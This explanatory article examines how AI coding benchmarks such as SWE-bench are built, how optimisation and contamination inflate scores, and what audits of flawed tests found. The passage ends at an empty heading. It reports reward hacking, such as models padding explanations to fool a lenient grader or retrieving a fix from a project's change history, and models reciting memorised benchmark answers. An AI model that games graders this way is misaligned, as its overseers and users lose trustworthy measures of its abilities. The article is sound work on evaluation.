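# Benchmark Optimisation and Misleading Signals of AI Progress

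## What is a benchmark score, and what is it taken to show?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading attempts at them. Researchers and companies run different AI models on the same tasks and publish each model's score, usually the percentage of tasks it solved. Benchmarks exist for mathematics, medicine, law and weather forecasting. Some of the best known are for programming, largely because a computer can easily grade a program by running it.

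*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces AI benchmarking to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, needed a way to tell whether the AI work it funded was making progress. It began to set concrete problems, publish data for building solutions, and score every team on data the teams had not seen. Machine learning researchers now usually justify a new idea by showing that it outscores earlier methods on a benchmark.

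People usually use a benchmark score to judge an ability they care about. A company choosing a coding assistant, for example, wants to know whether the model can do the company's programming work. That ability is the target, and the share of benchmark tasks passed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The two can rise together for years, but one can also change without the other.

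### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark has tasks, a grader and a metric. The grader is the program or person that decides whether each attempt succeeds, and the metric turns these decisions into one number. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the grader compares the model's final answer with a stored one, and the metric is the percentage of matches. Running a model also requires a harness, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, time and retries. The harness may do little more than pass on the question for a word problem, but for a programming task it has to let the model open files, run commands and edit code.

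SWE-bench, for several years the standard test of AI programming, has all of these parts in a fairly elaborate form. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, the website where programmers store and discuss code. Users there post "issues", mostly bug reports and feature requests, and programmers answer them with "pull requests", which are proposed changes to the code. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each fix and kept only the cases where the fix made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

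One SWE-bench task concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had reported that a function named kernS crashed when given the expression (2*x)/(x-1). The model receives that report and the codebase as it was before the fix. It has to find the fault and produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. An average SWE-bench codebase has about 3,000 files.

The grader applies the patch and runs two groups of tests, both hidden from the model. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which presents the SymPy task as a good example, describes both groups. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed; here, a test calls kernS on the same expression and checks that it returns the right algebra. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the original fix, and are there to catch patches that break something else.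 Nobody reads the code; the task counts as solved if every test in both groups passes, and otherwise earns no credit.

Hidden tests can catch subtle errors. In a task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, Jimenez and colleagues describe a model that edited the correct function but wrote it as though a certain user setting were always on. The patch failed a test that ran the code with the setting off.

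Graders can also be wrong in either direction. A false fail is a good solution that the grader rejects. OpenAI gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where a user had complained that the code ignored a certain option. The hidden test passes only if the new code prints one exact warning message, whose wording the project's programmers settled in a discussion the model never sees. A false pass is a bad solution that the grader accepts, typically because no test covers the case in which it breaks. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) made an early measurement of false passes by adding many more tests to HumanEval, an older coding benchmark, and regrading a range of models. Success rates on a single attempt fell by as much as 19.3%, because some programs that had passed the original tests were incorrect.

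### From verdicts to a percentage

The usual metric for code is pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all tasks. Its general form, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts at a problem, counting the c attempts that pass, and computing

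pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. If 2 attempts out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is already 78%.

The score depends heavily on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. The higher figure assumes that someone with access to the tests picks out a correct attempt. A variant of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when any of a hundred attempts could count, but 44.5% when the researchers kept only the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability. The lower figure is closer to what a user without ready-made tests would get.

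The harness can affect the score even more. In 2024 OpenAI noted that GPT-4's published results on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with the best one. Some testers now name the harness along with the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for instance, gives GPT-6 Astra a 67 on its coding index when the model runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and compares that with rival models running in their own companies' tools. This is a fair way to compare products, but it doesn't show how much of each score is due to the model.

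### A short history of coding benchmarks

HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, consists of 164 small programming problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description in words, and the model writes the rest. The team wrote the problems by hand because its models had trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to many existing exercises. Researchers had previously graded generated code mostly by how closely its text matched a reference solution, but Chen and colleagues showed that incorrect programs often scored higher on this measure than working ones. HumanEval instead runs tests on the code, which is a better proxy for the ability to write correct code.

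The problems were also tiny and had an average of 7.7 tests each. SWE-bench was designed in response, with tasks that involve navigating a large body of existing code. At its release in 2023, the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of them.

Some of that difficulty came from faulty tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three reviewers per task, and dropped any task in which even one reviewer saw a serious defect, such as a vague description or an unfair test. This removed 68.3% of the sample. In August 2024, OpenAI published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the rise came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as they should if the review had removed impossible ones.

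SWE-bench Verified then became a standard part of model announcements. By February 2026 the leading score was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites faulty tests and contamination (test questions or answers in a model's training data), and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with both difficulty and contamination in mind. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines. All 1,865 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro need at least ten, and the reference solutions, which are the original human-written changes, average 107 lines across four files. The team published 731 of the tasks. Another 858 stay private so that the team can check later whether models have become unduly good at the public ones, and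 the remaining 276 come from code bought from start-up companies. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the start-up ones. The start-up code may be harder, or models may do better on code that was in their training data, and the two percentages alone cannot separate these explanations.

By late 2026 there was no longer a single standard benchmark. *SWE-bench Pro* remains in use: *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which presents a scientific model, reports results on it and on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine languages other than Python. The model's developers also altered the official test environment so that models could not look up the answer in a project's change history. OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently features Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out through the command line. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models in November, and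 *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports a comparison of the two on Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode 2.0. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with finished projects instead of benchmark scores, including a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took 30 hours.

Benchmark tasks are also getting longer. An average attempt at one of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) uses 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. When the benchmark appeared in June, leading models solved fewer than 30% of its tasks.

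### Where the pressure comes in

Once a benchmark is popular, people start trying to raise scores on it. Optimisation pressure is any process that favours higher scores, and it does not require anyone to cheat.

Benchmark optimisation begins during training, when a developer rewards a model for solving tasks like those in the benchmark. Jimenez and colleagues made this easy from the start by releasing SWE-bench with 19,000 training examples of the same kind, which they took from 37 other projects so that no test item would leak into the training data.

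Choosing the best of several versions can also inflate a score. Chen and colleagues ran some of the older models in their comparison at three settings of randomness and reported the best of the three results. They disclosed this, and with three settings the distortion is probably small. A developer who picks the best of several hundred candidate models in the same way is selecting partly for luck.

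Researchers across a field also drop methods that do not raise scores on a popular benchmark. In computer vision, techniques such as dropout and batch normalisation became popular because they improved results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) warns that years of such selection can fit methods to one test even if nobody trains on its questions. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful as a measure once people make it a target.

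### Construct validity

Psychologists have long faced a version of this problem, because nobody can observe intelligence or conscientiousness directly and a questionnaire may measure something else. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

Bean and colleagues examined how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. From 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, they used keywords, an automated screen and manual checks to select 445 that each introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the papers using a common questionnaire, which covered the phenomenon each benchmark was meant to measure, the tasks, the metric, and the claims the authors made.

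Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Most defined the phenomenon they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. This omission matters because, on a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points from the choice of tasks alone, so a two-point lead over another model may well be noise.

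These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately, and the review leaves out benchmarks that companies release without going through a conference. A missing argument for validity does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, for example, but they worry about people describing a score on it as evidence of "logical reasoning".

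Most people take reasoning to mean robust reasoning, which still solves problems when the wording, format, setting or length of the task changes. A fixed set of questions may not include any of those changes. For example, some benchmarks take their problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. The numbers in these problems are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict success with larger numbers, as Bean and colleagues note.

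Coding scores are also taken to show more than they measure. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, call the gap between a score and the claim based on it a "meaning gap". One of their examples is the launch of the Chinese model Qwen3-Coder. The model's developers reported results on eight coding-related benchmarks, five of them about SWE-bench-style issue fixing, and described the results as exceptional performance in coding. Another company's blog then cited the SWE-bench score as a sign that Chinese models were "winning".

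Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score measures performance on one dataset. They argue that any broader conclusion requires assumptions, and that stronger conclusions require more of them. They write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply the inference I.

Suppose a model solves 80% of SWE-bench Verified. The most modest inference is that it would solve about 80% of further issues collected in the same way from the same projects. Even this holds only if the model is independent of the test tasks, the tasks are independent draws from a single population, and there are enough of them. Contamination violates the first condition. The tasks are also drawn unevenly, since by Shibaev and colleagues' count 46% of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

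Anyone who concludes that the model is good at fixing bugs in general must also assume that the result would hold in other languages and codebases. Calling the model good at software engineering means assuming that skill at fixing reported issues indicates skill at the rest of the job, including design and review. A firm that treats the score as a measure of usefulness assumes that the grader penalises the mistakes that would cost the firm money.

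Scores can still be useful. In the best evidence that Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss, researchers rebuilt ImageNet from scratch with new photographs. Existing models did 11 to 14% worse on the new set, but their order stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supported claims about which model was better, but not claims about how often a model would be right on other images. The ranking is enough for an engineer choosing between two methods, but a company deciding whether to let a model change its code without human review needs to know the actual error rate.

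## Why does optimising a score make it a worse measure?

Goodhart's law comes from a 1975 paper on monetary policy, in which Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". A central bank might notice that spending rises and falls with the amount of money in circulation. If the bank then restricts that amount to slow spending, lenders and borrowers can switch to forms of credit outside the official count, and the pattern stops being useful.

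The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a stronger claim in *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979). He argued that heavy use of an indicator in decision-making corrupts the indicator and also distorts the activity it tracks. One of his examples is the "clearance rate", the share of crimes that a police department solves. Where officials judged departments by this rate, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. In many cases, these probably included some that the burglar had not committed. This practice made both the crime statistics and the sentencing wrong.

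Campbell's closest parallel to AI benchmarks comes from Texarkana, where schools paid outside contractors to tutor children who were behind, with payment based on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to items on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been to raise scores on that one test. Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost their value once the scores became the goal. People still disagreed about whether it was acceptable to tutor pupils on similar items from other tests, as AI developers do now.

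The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an anthropologist's essay on the spread of audits in British universities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern formulation to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin. The wording is a little too strong, because measures rarely stop working all at once, and how far they degrade depends on what is pushing the score up.

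### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a metric can make it a worse measure. The "regulator" in the paper has a goal but cannot observe it directly, so it favours whatever scores well on some metric. For AI coding, the regulator could be a developer choosing between versions of a model or a company choosing which model to buy.

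In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. If a developer releases the highest-scoring of twenty versions, for example, that version is probably better than average but also lucky, perhaps because the benchmark happened to include many bugs of a type the version handles well. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because it arises with any inexact metric.

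Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. For example, an automated code reviewer might learn from patches of 5 to 100 lines, where longer patches were usually more thorough. A model trained against this reviewer may start writing 2,000-line patches in which the extra length is just clutter. The relationship can also change near the top of a benchmark. At low scores, solving more tasks mostly requires more skill. Once a model has solved nearly all the fair tasks, the rest may have unfair tests, like the scikit-learn task with its exact warning message. Further gains are then more likely to come from having seen the answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind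 as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone raises the score without advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who trains pupils in test-taking. Two tests that used to agree will then agree less, because part of what they had in common has changed. In coding, a developer could drill a model on Django, which supplies almost half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Success on Django tasks may be a good sign of general programming skill among models without this drilling, but for the drilled model it is mainly a sign of familiarity with Django.

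Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A company that knows customers choose by benchmark score is in a similar position to the breeders. So is a model that is rewarded for passing tests and finds the original fix in the project's change history. The developers of Intern-S2-Preview blocked that route for this reason.

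These categories overlap. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories do not match the original discussions. The regressional effect is still worth separating because its size is easy to calculate and it does not make optimisation harmful on its own.

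### How much of a lead is luck?

Write a model's benchmark score P as the sum of its true ability T and an error E:

P = T + E

Ability here means the score that the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar tasks. Suppose that T and E are independent and follow normal distributions, and that E averages zero. The best prediction of T from P is then a straight line whose slope is the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. Because E is independent of T, that covariance is just var(T), and the variance of P is var(T) + var(E). If m is the average ability of the models under comparison, the expected ability of a model that scores p is therefore

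E[T | P = p] = m + (p − m) × var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)).

Suppose abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points and errors have one of 5. Ability then accounts for 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, of the variance in scores, so a model that scores 20 points above average has an expected ability 16 points above average. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 10, the fraction falls to one half, and a model with the same score has an expected ability only 10 points above average.

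The fraction of a lead that reflects real ability also falls when the models become more alike. If the leading models differ in ability by a standard deviation of only 2 points, and the error is also 2 points, then on average half of any lead is error. A benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones well can therefore still rank the top five poorly.

In this calculation, a higher score always means higher expected ability. A developer who can choose only by score should still choose the highest scorer, but expect it to do somewhat worse on a fresh test. Gao and colleagues draw the same conclusion from a version of this formula, which implies that if true quality falls while the proxy keeps rising, either the errors are of a different kind or another mechanism is at work.

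The effect also depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of a goal and an error, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the errors are normally distributed. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the highest scores come mostly from huge errors, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among top scorers. Errors in a percentage score are bounded, but contamination can have a roughly similar effect. If most models' scores are off by a point or two and one weak model has memorised enough answers to gain thirty points, the weak model may rank first.

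The error from using a limited number of tasks is much milder. For a score of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 points. If a developer has 20 versions that would each solve 80% of such tasks in the long run, and their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will appear about 3.3 points better than it is, on average. This is because the largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. With 200 versions, the figure is about 4.9 points. The inflation grows slowly with the number of versions, but even with fairly few, luck can produce a lead as large as those often reported in model announcements.

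The 3.3-point estimate assumes independent errors, so it is too high for most real comparisons. Much of the standard error comes from luck in which 500 tasks the benchmark includes, and all 20 versions face the same 500. If those tasks happen to be easy, every version scores too high, which doesn't help any one of them win. Versions of one model also tend to fail on the same tasks. If they all failed on exactly the same ones, their scores would be identical and the developer couldn't pick a lucky winner. If the errors of every pair of versions have a correlation of r, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut it to about 1.7 points.

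High correlations do occur in practice. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. They found that the scores of the 50 best entries rose and fell together across different splits of the test data, and concluded that these entries must have been failing on roughly the same items.

### Reusing a hidden test

The calculation for 20 versions also assumes that the developer tests them all once and then stops. Developers more often look at the scores, change the model and test again. This adaptive reuse can inflate scores much faster.

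Machine learning researchers normally hold back some data from training, called a holdout set, to estimate how well a model will do on new cases. The estimate is fair only if the model does not depend on the holdout set, and every score the developer sees can make it do so. Suppose the organisers of a 500-question test keep the answers secret and publish only scores. A participant who changes one answer and resubmits will see the score rise by 0.2 points, fall by 0.2 points or stay the same. The participant then knows whether the new answer is better than the old one, and with enough patience could repeat this for every question.

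The leak can also happen when nobody is trying to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples. Each example had random values for 10,000 variables and one of two labels assigned at random, so no method could predict the labels of new examples with more than 50% accuracy. The analyst looked for variables that were correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout data, and combined the 500 strongest into one classifier.

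With 10,000 useless variables, many will correlate with the label in the same direction in both datasets by chance, and this check selects those variables. The final classifier scored over 63% on both the training and holdout data, but did no better than random guessing on fresh data.

Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy called Thresholdout, an algorithm through which the analyst must query the holdout set. If a result on the training data roughly matches the holdout result, the algorithm only confirms the match, which reveals very little about the holdout set. If the two differ, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. When the researchers planted 20 variables with a real but weak relationship to the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

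Blum and Hardt showed how quickly a participant could deliberately inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard. On a test with yes-or-no answers, an attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each question. Each set kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The false gain grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of questions. For 4,000 questions, a rough calculation gives a score of about 57% after 400 submissions and 64% after 1,600.

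Blum and Hardt's leaderboard, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so participants learn almost nothing from small chance variations. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, however the participant chooses them.

Blum and Hardt also found that the worst case is not typical. The Kaggle contest had 200 teams and 1,785 valid submissions, and Kaggle computed the public scores from 3,600 items and the final ranking from another 8,400. The results showed little sign of overfitting. The leading entries did slightly better on the unseen items, by an amount consistent with chance. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already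 following the Ladder's rule. This may also help explain why the ranking of ImageNet models survived years of reuse.

Public coding benchmarks reveal more about their tests than a leaderboard does. Anyone can run SWE-bench Verified on their own machines as often as they like and see which tasks a model failed and why. The people deciding how to train the model next can also read the tests, even though the model can't see them during an attempt.

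### Optimising past the peak

Luck and leaked answers inflate a score without necessarily making the model worse. But with enough optimisation, true quality can fall while the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this in 2022 using reward models, which are AI models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to grade new ones. Developers use reward models where no simple test exists, for example to train a chatbot to write helpful summaries.

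Collecting enough human judgements to track true quality would have been expensive, so the team used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called its scores "gold" and used its choices to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers and the one the proxy scores highest is selected. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

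With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score fitted the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and any further optimisation lowers it. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000, where it still held.

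They attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of all the answers in its training data. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more training data also improved the results, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model did not reach its peak noticeably sooner than a smaller one. This last result is a poor guide to current systems because the team tested only two sizes and warned that their models, from the GPT-3 generation, were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately.

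Developers can postpone the decline by retraining the reward model on fresh judgements as the language model changes. Under Gao and colleagues' assumptions, splitting the optimisation into k rounds raises the final gold score by an amount proportional to log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing returns from retraining. It describes a similar decline under methods such as DPO, which train on people's choices without a separate reward model.

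Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. If K is well below log M, the developer is wasting information, and if it is well above, the extra optimisation has nothing reliable to work with and may do damage. More data helps very slowly, because doubling the limit that it sets means raising M to the fourth power. The team tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion and as many as 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

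Unlike the learned graders in this work, a test suite for code doesn't drift as a model's answers become more unusual. But its gaps are fixed, and a model that trains against it for long enough has many chances to find them.

### When optimisation does no harm

A proxy can be inaccurate and still be safe to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the highest-scoring answer is still the best one. Similarly, ten impossible tasks in a 500-task coding benchmark would lower every model's maximum score by two percentage points, but they wouldn't favour one model over another unless a model found a way to pass them.

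In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tested which grading errors matter, using a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. The task used access-control policies, which are sets of rules that allow or block a request based on features such as the user's role and the type of data. A language model had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out which features caused the decision in each one. The team trained a small model with this exact grader and with several deliberately flawed ones, and tracked the true reward throughout.

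Training with the exact grader raised the true reward from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. One flawed grader could not tell apart some closely related features, such as three flags describing the data in a request. This flaw did almost no harm, as the true reward still reached 0.844 in one run and 0.806 in another. Random errors in reading which features the model had cited made training less effective but did not push it in the wrong direction.

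The damaging grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. It did not penalise irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features where three would do. Its score from this grader reached 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667, below its starting value. Another grader checked only whether the model had named the right decision. The model almost always had, so nearly every attempt got full marks and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

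These results fit a test that the team ran before any training. They took pairs of explanations of different quality and measured how often each grader preferred the worse one. The grader that confused related features preferred the worse explanation 3% of the time, the one that ignored padding 21%, and the one that looked only at the decision 50%, which is no better than chance. The team also recorded whether each grader tended to score explanations too high or too low. At the same rate of wrong preferences, scoring too high did more damage than scoring too low, as long as the model could produce the behaviour that the grader overrated.

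The evidence comes from small models on one narrow kind of task. The amount of damage varied a good deal between set-ups, but the padding grader lowered the true reward in all ten replication runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them.

A test suite with too few tests is the coding equivalent of a generous grader. Arunkumar and colleagues describe the graders used in mathematics and code as exact. That is true of programs that check formal proofs but not of most test suites, as the regrading of HumanEval showed. If a test wrongly fails correct programs and no model can get around it, it lowers every model's score by about the same amount. But if a test suite gives full marks to bad programs, and those are easier to write than correct ones, training will produce more of them.

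## What did the audits of SWE-bench find?

In the six months to February 2026, the leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 attempts. Another team checked any problem a reviewer reported.

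OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required one particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

The tests for the task pylint-4551 are too narrow. Pylint checks Python code, and its pyreverse component draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user had complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the labels in Python code that mark a value as text, a number and so on. The programmer who fixed this added a helper function named get_annotation. The hidden tests import that function by name, but the name is not in the task description. A model can make pyreverse display type hints correctly and still fail, because the test file crashes on its import line before any test runs.

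In sympy-18199 the tests are too wide. The task description covers one bug in nthroot_mod, a SymPy function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a mod p, where only remainders after division by p matter. The function misses the solution x = 0 when a is divisible by p. But the original pull request fixed three separately reported bugs in this function, and its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug in the description and then failed the tests for the other two.

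The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. The true share is probably higher, since the audit did not cover the other 362. The selection also made false passes hard to find, because o3 would usually have passed any task with very weak tests, and such tasks would then have been left out. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page about the research group's own runs of the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

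### Models that remembered the fix

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark. In one of them, django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django may have added an edit_only parameter around version 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

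A programmer who had used later versions of Django might also have known this, so knowing it is not quite the same as memorising an answer sheet. But unfair tests like this one favour models that know how the project changed after the bug report.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and gold patch (the original human-written fix). It then had 15 turns to draw out memorised information from the other model, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the other model revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much itself. OpenAI staff reviewed the published examples.

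All three models reproduced parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact code change for a Django task when given the task's ID and a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted word for word a comment that the fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of the description and the patch, including the line numbers.

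This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, but much weaker evidence about the effect on their scores. OpenAI did not report how many tasks produced strong results, and a model that recites a fix after persistent prompting may not recall it during a normal attempt. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure during training, but it did not estimate how many points that exposure added.

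*The SWE-Bench Illusion*, an earlier and simpler experiment, tested whether models could name the file containing a bug after reading only the issue, with no access to the code. The best accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside SWE-bench. Some of this gap could come from models' general familiarity with famous projects like Django, which would also help them do real work on those projects.

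Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, rejects the argument that public data makes the benchmark invalid. He points out that scores were close to zero at first, which shows that models had not memorised the answers. This is a good argument about the models of 2023, which had trained on plenty of public code and still failed. Later models could also have learned from the benchmark itself and from later writing about it, so the early scores do not show whether they memorised the answers.

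### The replacement fails too

In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had produced a complete gold patch. Five months later OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The starting figure is close to the 23% that Deng and colleagues give in their conclusion for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. But they also report the 41.8% for GPT-5 mentioned earlier, and the rise looks smaller if measured from that run.

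An automated filter first read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them judge whether a programmer could work out an unstated requirement from the project's conventions. A researcher made the final decision on each task and judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged.

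OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. Three cause false fails: overly strict tests (which it previously called narrow tests), underspecified prompts (previously wide tests), and misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour. The fourth kind, low-coverage tests, causes false passes because the tests check too little of the requested feature to catch incomplete work.

One misleading prompt asks the model to convert entries in a table of contents to text, and specifies the format down to individual spaces. Its examples have one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

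The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents chose in 4.1%. OpenAI attributes many of the flaws to how SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro collect tasks. Programmers wrote the original tests to check one change, often after a long discussion, and had no reason to make them accept every other valid solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

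### Scores above the ceiling

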